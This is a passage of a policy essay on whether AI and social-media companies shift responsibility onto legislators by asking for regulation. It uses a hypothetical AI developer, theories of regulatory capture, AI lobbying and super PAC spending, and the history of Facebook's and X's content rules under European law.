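Suppose that a law fines any company that drops the limit $4 million a year. Dropping it now earns Tarn $6 million instead of $10 million if Corrie keeps it, and $1 million instead of $5 million if Corrie does not. Keeping the limit is now better in both cases, so both companies keep it and earn $8 million each. Tarn therefore has a selfish and sincere reason to want this law.

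In *Gun for Hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) studied a game in which players could contribute to a common good or leave the cost to others. Players paid for an outside enforcer more than 70 percent of the time when given the chance. A company that asks a government to bind it along with its rivals may therefore be sincere.

The problem does not explain why a company would fail to say what the rule should be. Tarn loses 3 million dollars by keeping the limit while Corrie drops it. But it can publish the limit it wants, promise to obey it from the day Corrie has to, and keep earning 5 million until then. In the table, Tarn gains nothing by staying silent, and its silence makes the law harder to write.

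The table may leave out some disadvantages. Reporters would ask why Tarn did not already follow its own proposal, and a victim's lawyer might quote the proposal in court. But these are both forms of blame, and a company that stays silent to avoid them is doing what Weaver described. A company has a better excuse if it cannot yet measure a danger and so may not know where the limit belongs, as was perhaps true of OpenAI in 2023. It can still say that it doesn't know, and what it would need to find out.

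The problem also does not excuse every missing limit. If some customers preferred a safer product, so that Tarn earned 6 instead of 2 when only it kept the limit, Tarn would do better to keep the limit even after Corrie had dropped its own. Refusing the rare customer who wants to attack a water plant probably costs a company few sales, while holding back a whole model could cost it a great deal. A company therefore has to make the argument separately for each limit.

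The table also omits everyone who drinks the water. Suppose attacks cost them 40 million dollars a year when both companies drop the limit and 30 million when only Corrie does, since some attackers would switch to Corrie. By acting alone, Tarn would give up 3 million to spare other people 10 million. If every attacker switched, Tarn's sacrifice would protect nobody, and the case for waiting would be much stronger. Tarn should therefore publish any evidence it has about how many attackers would switch.

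### Two objections

Whether a company is passing the buck depends on what it could do, what it did and whom it held responsible, not on its motives. Outsiders cannot observe its motives, but they can find out a good deal about the other three. An executive who sincerely believes that Congress is to blame for the attack on the water plant is still passing the buck if the company could have prevented it. Setting a sensible limit and answering for it is not buck-passing, even if the executive's motives are cynical.

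The other objection is that a good rule is good whatever the motive of the company that asked for it. If the legislature adopts a limit of 5 after two years, the limit does protect people equally well whatever Tarn's motive was, and Tarn deserves some credit if its request brought the law forward. But if Tarn's unrestricted model made one attack possible every six months, there were four attacks before the law took effect. The law does not help the people harmed in those attacks, which Tarn could have prevented by setting its own limit.

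### Signs of buck-passing

The clearest sign of buck-passing is that a company could act today and does not. Outsiders can often check this without seeing its accounts. A rival may already enforce a similar limit and stay in business, or the company may enforce one in another product or country. If so, the company needs to explain why it cannot do the same here.

It is also a bad sign if a company mentions the missing rule mainly when it is blamed for a harm. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. A company that first calls for a law in the week after an accident is probably reacting. An early request is more persuasive, especially if it includes a worked-out proposal. But asking early, as Tarn did when it requested a limit before the attack, does not settle the matter, because a vague request can be an excuse prepared in advance.

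Finally, the company may keep the decision in practice. Facebook went on removing posts under its own rules while it asked governments to write the rules. One test is what would change in the product if the legislature answered tomorrow. Very little would change if Tarn may choose which simulated plants the government laboratory uses. A company with an interim line also keeps the decision, but it has to answer for that line. If Tarn's chief executive says, "We chose 5, and it is our responsibility until the law says otherwise", Tarn is not passing the buck, even if 5 turns out to be too high.

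## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

Tarn could take full responsibility for its limit of 5 and still spend the next two years making sure that the law suited Tarn. It might persuade the legislature to adopt the same limit, which Tarn's older model passes and a rival's model fails, or to drop the limit altogether. Either could be regulatory capture, because the law would serve Tarn rather than the public.

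### Why a company might want a rule

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. A government can keep new firms out of a market, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and an industry can offer votes and money in return. A few companies with millions at stake will organise to get such favours, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting them. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line when it warns legislators about hasty technology laws.

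One of Stigler's examples was a threshold, the weight limit that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits protected roads, but they also protected railways, which were losing freight to trucks. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farmers used many trucks, where railways had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. Both the railways' interest and the state of the roads therefore helped to explain how high the limits were.

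Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. The company profits if higher prices or new customers bring in more than the rule costs it. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies this reasoning to AI.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $6 million a year on testing and paperwork. Tarn, a large developer, has 10 million subscribers and earns $20 a year from each after its other costs, or $200 million. Beck, a small rival, earns the same $20 from each of its 200,000 subscribers, or $4 million. The law costs Tarn 60 cents per subscriber and Beck $30. Beck would now lose $2 million a year, so it closes.

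If all of Beck's subscribers move to Tarn, they bring in $4 million, but Tarn still ends up $2 million worse off than it was without the law. If there are five companies like Beck and all of them close, Tarn gains a million subscribers and $20 million, and its profit rises from $200 million to $214 million. Tarn breaks even at 300,000 new subscribers, so it has a selfish reason to lobby for the law if it expects more than that.

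If developers with fewer than 500,000 subscribers are exempt, however, Beck and the other small companies pay nothing and stay open, while Tarn pays its $6 million and gains no subscribers. Altman's offer in 2023 to exempt smaller companies therefore counts against the theory that he wanted licences to shut them out.

The exemption can still help Tarn against a growing company. With 499,999 subscribers, Beck would earn almost $10 million. One more subscriber would make it liable for the $6 million and cut its profit to about $4 million, and it would need 800,000 subscribers to earn $10 million again. Beck might reasonably decide to stay small. A legislature could avoid this by phasing in the cost. It would also have to consider that subscriber count is a poor measure of danger, since a tiny company's model might be as good at breaking into water plants as Tarn's.

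Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that serve private interests win public support. Baptists had moral reasons for wanting laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and the bootleggers could quietly support the politicians who acted on it. R Street casts groups that warn about AI's harms as the Baptists, whose framing of the problem gives industry lobbyists an opportunity to shape the rules in their favour.

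In Bruce Yandle's story, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them for profit. Similar alliances may form in favour of AI regulation, but they can also form against it. Someone who sincerely cares about open-source software or competition with China can make a respectable argument for the light rules that an investor wants for other reasons. Yandle's story also doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about Sunday drinking.

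### What would prove capture

It is easy to tell a story of this kind about almost any law, because almost any law helps somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had become too quick to allege capture, and the book sets a standard of proof. Somebody who alleges capture should:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others can challenge.
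2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

The case in which Tarn picked the simulated plants meets this standard. The legislature wanted to keep out models that broke into more than 2 plants in 100. Tarn asked for the power to choose the plants, and its choice let through a model that had broken into 3. The threshold stayed strict, so anyone who looked only at the threshold would have missed the capture.

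If the legislature had instead copied Tarn's limit of 5, the third part would be easy to prove, because Tarn wanted 5, said so and got it. The first two parts would be hard to prove, because 5 might be the right number. A critic would have to argue for a different number and explain why the legislature would probably have chosen it without Tarn.

The standard requires only an intent to move the policy. Tarn's executives may believe that what is good for Tarn is good for the country. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, similarly notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

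Critics of AI licensing usually have Stigler's kind of capture in mind, in which strict rules keep competitors out. But an industry can also capture regulation by weakening it, which Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", or by delaying or preventing it. The two kinds leave opposite evidence. A company that wants to shut out rivals asks for costly duties that it can afford, while a company that wants to avoid regulation asks for exemptions, voluntary standards or more time. A company may also want strict rules for others and loose ones for itself.

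### Two studies of AI companies' influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people who follow AI policy, mostly researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most were concerned that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of these, an economist, thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Tarn's $6 million would be 0.6 percent of that.

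The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important. The experts' examples of agenda-setting included warnings about an arms race with China and the companies' own choice of how to measure harm.

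They also included companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's. This is awkward, because a company ought to set an interim line, and a well-drafted one gives legislators something to copy. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, to avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Legislators therefore need someone outside the company who can tell them whether the line is in the right place.

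The interviews are better evidence of what informed outsiders worried about than of what companies achieved. The sample was small, Wei and colleagues recruited it partly through people they knew, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm had wide support. This makes the first part of Carpenter's standard hard to meet.

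In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far more alarmed and want the public to treat capture as an emergency. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. From these meetings and earlier research, the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and retaliation against whistleblowers. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits.

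They found 249 instances. All but 11 of the Reuters stories contained at least one. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading existing laws. Companies and governments most often justified such behaviour by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape or that the national interest requires restraint.

Two team members read each article separately. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

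The bigger difficulty is that many of the mechanisms do not require a change in the law. A lobbying meeting counts, and so does a company's disregard for copyright. By Carpenter's standard, this is mostly evidence that companies act, and does not show whether policy changed or whether the public lost as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, but their list is useful for knowing where to look for it.

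### What OpenAI asked for and what it opposed

OpenAI was lobbying on the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, before Altman asked the Senate for a law that had not been written. In September 2022, it sent European officials a paper on the draft. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties of transparency and human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat such systems as inherently high risk, and gave their makers a shorter list of duties.

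Eight days after his Senate testimony in May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The European text moved toward OpenAI's position, and OpenAI had lobbied for this. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made. Whether the public lost is also debatable. The same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and someone with no financial interest in AI could think that the law should regulate the screening rather than the model. Altman's testimony was consistent with this position, since he had told senators that the models available at the time did not need a licence.

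In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California.

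Among other developers, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it, though it would probably have covered his company, xAI. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had happened. Legislators accepted many of the amendments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

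Anthropic's part in this is a good test of the standard. The company asked for a weaker bill and got one, so its lobbying moved policy toward an industry position. Whether this was capture depends on how officials would have used the original power to act early, which nobody can tell from the lobbying alone. It looks like capture if that power would have prevented a disaster. But if officials would have used it to punish reasonable safety plans that they happened to dislike, Anthropic improved the bill.

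In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access to models and knowledge, and would get relief from state AI bills. OpenAI counted 781 of these bills that year. The Washington Post reported that Altman told senators at the May 2025 hearing it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. Two years earlier, he had asked for an agency with the power to require that approval.

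OpenAI's record up to 2024 can be read as a fairly consistent view that rules should be national and should apply to more powerful models than those on sale. Its 2025 statements do not fit that reading, because OpenAI was asking for less regulation even though models had become more powerful. It may have had good reasons. Chinese developers had caught up faster than many Americans expected, and a new administration was hostile to regulation, so a licence may have seemed both riskier and less attainable. But a legislator who relied on OpenAI's 2023 offer would have found that the company no longer stood by it.

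### Lobbying and election spending

Companies also pay to influence legislators. In 2025, the largest technology and AI companies together spent more than $100 million on lobbying in the United States for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. These totals include lobbying on other issues, such as taxes and antitrust, so they overstate the spending on AI rules.

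The election money is easier to connect to AI. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other in the 2026 midterms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The figures in the table come from the writer Molly White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The Public First figures date from late October 2026, before the election, and the Leading the Future figures date from early December.

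| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, its staff and the network's own nonprofit |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

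Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Their gifts are personal, so they are better evidence about OpenAI's leaders and investors than about OpenAI's policy. Public First's spending exceeds its listed income, presumably because super PACs have to report spending on candidates sooner than income.

Both networks have claimed larger sums than these. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $125 million. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the other network, said it had raised $80 million. Both networks include nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, so outsiders cannot fully check these claims.

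Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, on condition that the money not be used to influence elections. The condition limits only the direct use of the money, because paying for a group's public education work can free its other funds for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to Stan. Meta concentrated on state politics. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that the company put $65 million into its own political groups and took $25 million back in October. In California, technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

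The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. One candidate, Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Fortune (2026) counted $27 million from AI groups on the two sides, including safety groups outside the Public First network. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and announced that he would not take his cues from either company.

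Its largest general-election expenditure, $5.2 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may have bought influence despite the defeats. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of Leading the Future's money went to candidates in safe seats, who did not need it to win but might remember it. Leading the Future copied the model of a network that the cryptocurrency industry had built. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto network's power in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of it. If so, the influence would show in bills that nobody introduces, which are very hard to count.

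By Carpenter's standard, the election money is strong evidence of intent and action, but not of a change in policy. Proving capture would require finding a rule that legislators weakened or abandoned and connecting that change to the money.

### What the companies can say in reply

A company can point out that regulators need its knowledge, and Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable. But the same people provide both useful and self-interested information. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a cryptocurrency hearing to which an exchange had sent former officials with real expertise in cybercrime. They gave legislators a mixture of real help and points that suited the company. Government-employed experts and independently funded researchers could help to separate the two. A company can use its knowledge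 to justify testifying and sharing test results, but not campaign spending, which teaches legislators nothing about how a model works.

It is also misleading to say that "the AI industry" wants one thing. The companies split over SB 1047, and in 2026 they spent money on opposing sides. This is a problem for the simple form of Stigler's theory, and rival lobbies may expose each other's weak arguments. But companies can disagree about a bill while each pursues its own advantage. Critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business, according to White's tracker, and this is plausible if a law would require what Anthropic already does. A company's support for a rule that forced it to change its own product would be better evidence that it was not just pursuing its own advantage.

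A company can oppose one bill and still want another, just as someone can vote against a badly drafted murder law without being in favour of murder. OpenAI's argument in 2024, that one national law would be better than many state laws, is also reasonable in itself. Fifty definitions of a dangerous model would cost companies a lot of money and might not protect anyone better than one would.

The important question is whether the company describes the law it does want and works to pass it. A company that wants a national rule could ask Congress to override state laws only when that rule takes effect. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would instead have exchanged state laws for a voluntary partnership. Companies put forward new federal proposals in 2026, after California and New York had passed their own laws. Legislators can ask whether those companies are spending as much to pass a national rule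 as they and their backers have spent to stop state laws.

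## What happened when social media companies asked for rules

Facebook asked for regulation four years before Altman did, so there has been time to see how governments responded and how the company reacted. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, made the request in the Washington Post in March 2019. In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, he called for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (being able to move one's data from one service to another). He wrote that lawmakers often told him Facebook had too much power over speech, "and frankly I agree".

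Zuckerberg suggested that outside bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them, and that regulation "set baselines for what's prohibited". Facebook would have let others name the harms and set at least part of the threshold. It would still have judged and removed individual posts, which nobody else could do at its scale, but outsiders would have checked how well it did so.

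He did not say what the baselines should be, although he could have proposed the detailed internal definitions of hate speech and terrorist propaganda that Facebook had published the year before. He was also writing in an American newspaper, and the First Amendment prevents Congress from banning most hate speech, so American legislators could not have set many of the baselines even if they had agreed with them.

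### The 2020 white paper

In February 2020, Facebook published a white paper by Monika Bickert, its vice president for content policy, explaining what the company wanted. *Charting a Way Forward* considers three options for regulators. They could require procedures such as channels for reporting posts, appeals and regular publication of enforcement data. They could set performance targets. Or they could define the harmful content that platforms must remove.

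Bickert favoured procedures. She listed qualities that a good definition would have, such as being enforceable at scale by people who know little about the speaker, but she did not propose one. Her reason was fair, because even liberal democracies disagree about which speech is illegal, and rules for moderators have to be more specific than laws.

This was a smaller offer than Zuckerberg's. Under a purely procedural law, Facebook would make all four decisions and the government would check that it made them in an orderly way. BNN Bloomberg (2020) noted that the paper called largely for measures Facebook already enforced. Making them law at the time would have changed little for Facebook's users, which is one of the signs of buck-passing.

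The targets would have required more of companies. A regulator could cap the "prevalence" of forbidden content, meaning the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. But Facebook didn't propose a number for the cap, and a cap does little to constrain a company that writes its own rules. Suppose that 12 of every 10,000 views on a platform go to posts that its rules count as hate speech, and the regulator's cap is 10. The platform could remove more posts, or it could narrow its definition of hate speech so that a third of those views no longer count, and report a prevalence of 8 without taking anything down. Bickert herself warned regulators about this incentive.

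She also gave them useful information that outsiders would have struggled to find. When Facebook's engineers built a better tool for detecting terrorist propaganda, it found posts that had been on the site for years, so the average time before removal rose considerably. A law that punished slow removal would have discouraged Facebook from building the tool. Companies ought to share this kind of knowledge with legislators, and in this case it is also an argument against strict deadlines.

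*Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation* (Douek, 2020), a response by a legal scholar of online speech, called Facebook's paper thoughtful but pointed out that the company did not need a law to become more open. For example, Facebook boasted of adding 800 versions of a video of the Christchurch mosque massacre to its blocking database, but nobody outside the company could verify the number or tell whether some versions came from news reports.

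European officials were less polite. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, met Zuckerberg on the day the paper came out and told reporters "It's not enough", according to Reuters (2020). He complained that Facebook had not spelled out its responsibilities or mentioned its market dominance, and said the company had to adapt to Europe. Another commissioner, Vera Jourova, said that Facebook could not "push away all the responsibility" and had to decide for itself what values it wanted to promote. That May, Breton said that a chief executive is ultimately the only one responsible, according to ETCentric's *EU Commissioner Holds Facebook Liable For Disinformation*.

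Jourova was accusing Facebook of shifting responsibility, and she was only partly right. Facebook was already enforcing its own interim rules without waiting for a law, and it employed 35,000 people to review content. Zuckerberg had said that same week that without regulation "we will continue doing our best", in remarks collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also conceded that good regulation might hurt Facebook's business in the near term, according to Fortune (2020), but he had not named a rule that would.

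### The Oversight Board

In his 2019 article, Zuckerberg also promised an independent body to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions. This became the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020. Facebook funded the board with $130 million in a trust that the company could not take back, so that members could rule against it without losing their funding. The board's ruling on a particular post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law, but the company can reject its recommendations about general policy.

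The board therefore makes the final decision in the few cases it hears, while the company keeps control of the categories and thresholds. At first, users could appeal to the board only when Facebook had taken a post down, though Bickert's paper had praised appeals against decisions to leave posts up. Douek was disappointed by this limit. The board gained the power to hear appeals against leaving posts up in 2021.

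The best-known case of the Oversight Board, which Facebook created, shows that such a body can refuse to make a decision the company is trying to avoid. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It wrote that by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". The board sent the question of the penalty back to Facebook, which chose a two-year suspension.

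On policy, the board can only persuade. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta, Facebook's parent company, counted 309 recommendations and said it had committed to implement or explore 81 percent of them. That figure is an upper limit on the board's success, because Meta can explore a recommendation without adopting it. The board usefully makes Meta give reasons in public, but it cannot supply what Zuckerberg said was missing in 2019, because the people subject to Facebook's rules did not choose the board's members and cannot remove them.

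### What European legislators decided

Germany had already legislated by the time Zuckerberg wrote his article. Its Network Enforcement Act, usually called the NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. The act created no new speech offences. It listed about twenty existing ones, such as incitement to hatred, and required platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. A platform that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million. German law therefore defined which posts were illegal, but the platforms' employees decided whether a reported post met that definition, within deadlines too short for a court ruling.

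Critics predicted that platforms would remove lawful posts because the act punished them for removing too little but not for removing too much. The companies' first reports did not show mass removal. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 362 of the 1,704 posts that people complained about under the act, or 21 percent, and YouTube removed 27 percent of about 215,000. But no one independent checked how many of the removed posts were unlawful. Facebook's complaint total was also low because its complaint form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for undercounting complaints. Facebook also checked reported posts against its own rules first and removed any that broke them, whether or not they were illegal.

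In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels and reported that around 99 percent of the German ones had been legal. This is strong evidence that lawful speech disappears from platforms in Germany, but only weak evidence that the NetzDG is the cause. Platforms also delete comments for breaking their own rules, people who run pages delete comments they dislike, and the group found that the share of legal comments was also high in France and Sweden. Isolating the law's effect would require comparing similar comments with and without the threat of a fine.

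The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, leaves the definition of illegal content to member states and existing EU law. For other harms, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, for instance to elections, public health or the well-being of children, and take reasonable measures against them. The act describes these risks in broad terms and sets no level at which any of them becomes unacceptable. X's 2025 risk assessment lists the company's own management, safety, engineering and legal teams among the assessors. Outside auditors then examine each platform's work, and the European Commission can fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

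Britain came closest to having a government draw up the list. The Online Safety Bill, as introduced in 2022, would have had ministers specify kinds of content that were legal but harmful to adults. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from each kind and say in their terms of service how they would treat it, though they could have chosen to leave it up. Conservative MPs and free-speech groups objected that companies would delete lawful speech to please the government. Ministers dropped these duties in November 2022, and the bill became the Online Safety Act a year later. Parliament kept definitions of lawful content that platforms must protect children from. For adults, the act provides for filtering tools and requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently.

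The table shows who makes each decision under these laws.

| | Names the category | Sets the threshold | Judges the case | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | Legislature | Criminal law | Platform | Platform, under threat of fines |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risks | EU legislators, broadly | Platform | Platform, then auditors and the Commission | Platform, under threat of fines |
| Online Safety Act, lawful content for adults | Mostly the platform | Platform | Platform | Platform, which the regulator can penalise for ignoring its own terms |

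European legislators mostly handed the decision about how to treat lawful but harmful speech back to companies. Douek had warned in 2020 that vague standards "outsource judgments to companies" and leave voters unable to hold legislators responsible for the trade-offs. The Digital Services Act has some of this weakness. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data, none of which depended on how much harmful speech is acceptable.

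The European law resembles the procedural regulation that Facebook had recommended and lobbied for, but that doesn't establish regulatory capture. Civil liberties groups also wanted legislators to keep away from lawful speech, with good reason, since a government with a list of harmful opinions may add its critics to it. And the EU added audits, risk assessments and large fines to Facebook's proposals. Someone who alleges capture would have to show that legislators would otherwise have defined harmful speech themselves, and that the public would have been better off if they had.

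This history weakens the case for Facebook's original request, because the company asked governments to settle a question that many of them could not constitutionally settle or had good reasons to leave alone. Facebook had enough lawyers to foresee this, so by Bartling and Fischbacher's measure it kept most of the responsibility for the result.

### Meta after the rules arrived

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stop searching automatically for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company still looks for illegal and high-severity content but relies on user reports for the rest. Meta made the changes without any legal requirement or outside approval. In April, the Oversight Board said that Meta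 had announced them hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing about their likely effect on human rights.

The new rules may be better than the old ones. Wrongly removing posts harms the people who wrote them, and by Meta's own figures it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent by mid-2025, though *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) later reported a rise in false positives. Even if the new rules are better, the change shows that a company's interim rules last only as long as it is willing to keep them. Zuckerberg said in 2019 that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own, and six years later he made several of the largest in one morning.

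In the same announcement he said that Europe had an increasing number of laws "institutionalizing censorship", and that Meta would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments that were going after American companies. Meta has also successfully challenged in court how the Commission calculated the fee that platforms pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Asking the president for help is open and lawful, but it is harder to reconcile with deference than going to court is, because European voters who support the act cannot vote out an American president who threatens their exports over it.

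Political advertising is the clearest test because Zuckerberg's request was unusually specific. In 2019 he complained that the laws covered candidates and elections but not divisive political issues, and asked legislators to update them and set standards for the whole industry. The EU then passed a regulation that covered issues as well as candidates. Meta called the requirements unworkable and stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU in October 2025.

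Google withdrew from the same market, which suggests that the regulation was in fact burdensome. Meta also withdrew openly and broke no rule, and in that sense it accepted regulation it did not want. Still, the episode is a warning to legislators not to assume that a company that asks for regulation will like what it gets, or even stay in the market.

### Elon Musk's legality standard

Facebook had lengthy rules of its own and asked governments for more, while Elon Musk proposed relying on the law instead of company rules. In April 2022, the day after Twitter accepted his offer to buy it, he wrote that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law". He argued that people who wanted less free speech would ask their government to pass laws restricting it, so a company that went further than the law was acting against the will of the people.

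This is a legality standard, and it is a purer argument for deference than anything Zuckerberg offered. But US courts would strike down laws against most kinds of hateful speech even if a majority wanted them, so the absence of such laws is weak evidence of what a majority would like a private company to host. In many places with harsher laws, obeying local law would mean being far more restrictive than Twitter's own rules, as Douek told Time in a remark that Columbia Journalism Review quotes.

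X, as Musk renamed Twitter, never applied the standard in full. It removed or labelled about 6.1 million posts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024, according to its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. Most of those posts would be legal in America. X did become more lenient towards the people who wrote them, suspending 2,326 accounts for hateful conduct in those six months, compared with 111,000 in a 2022 report cited by Social Media Today. The company sets its own limits on what it tolerates, and the law matters most when a government wants something removed.

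Twitter, now X, complies with government removal demands more often than it used to. The table shows the percentage of demands it acted on, by the company's own count. The 2021 figures come from Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov't Requests*, and those for early 2024 from the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X* and The Washington Times (2024). The last column gives the newest worldwide figures, from X's own report.

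| | July–December 2021 | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 51 | 71 | 82 |
| Japan | 44 | 79 | 84 |
| Turkey | not given | 68 | 86 |
| South Korea | not given | 73 | 90 |
| European Union | not given | 80 | 90 |
| India | 20 | not given | not given |

Musk bought the company in October 2022, between the periods covered by the first and second columns, but part of the rise came earlier. The Stockholm Center for Freedom notes that the rate for early 2024 was more than double the 2020 rate. That puts the 2020 rate below 36 percent, so the rate had already climbed about 15 points under the previous owners.

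Japan sent 71 percent of all demands in late 2024, so the overall rate mostly reflects how X treats Japan. But X also acted on 78 percent of demands from other countries (21,571 of 27,820), so Japan does not account for the high rate. The rate also counts a demand to remove an advertisement for illegal drugs the same as a demand to silence a journalist. If governments send more demands that are easy to accept, compliance rises even if X is no less willing to resist the others. The company's method of counting may also have changed. In *Removal Requests*, its report for late 2021, it combined several sorts of removal into what it called a simplified metric, and the 2024 report does not explain what counts as acting on a case.

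Another set of figures is more striking but less reliable. Twitter used to automatically send copies of government demands to Lumen, a public database at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk* calculated from these copies that the company fully complied with 50 percent of demands in the year before Musk took over and 83 percent in the following six months. It reported no outright refusals under him. But the 50 percent figure covers about 880 demands in a year, while the company counted 47,572 in half of 2021. Turkey's share of the sample also rose from 27 to 50 percent. Twitter stopped sending data in April 2023, and X published no full report until September 2024, so the months just after the takeover are the hardest to study.

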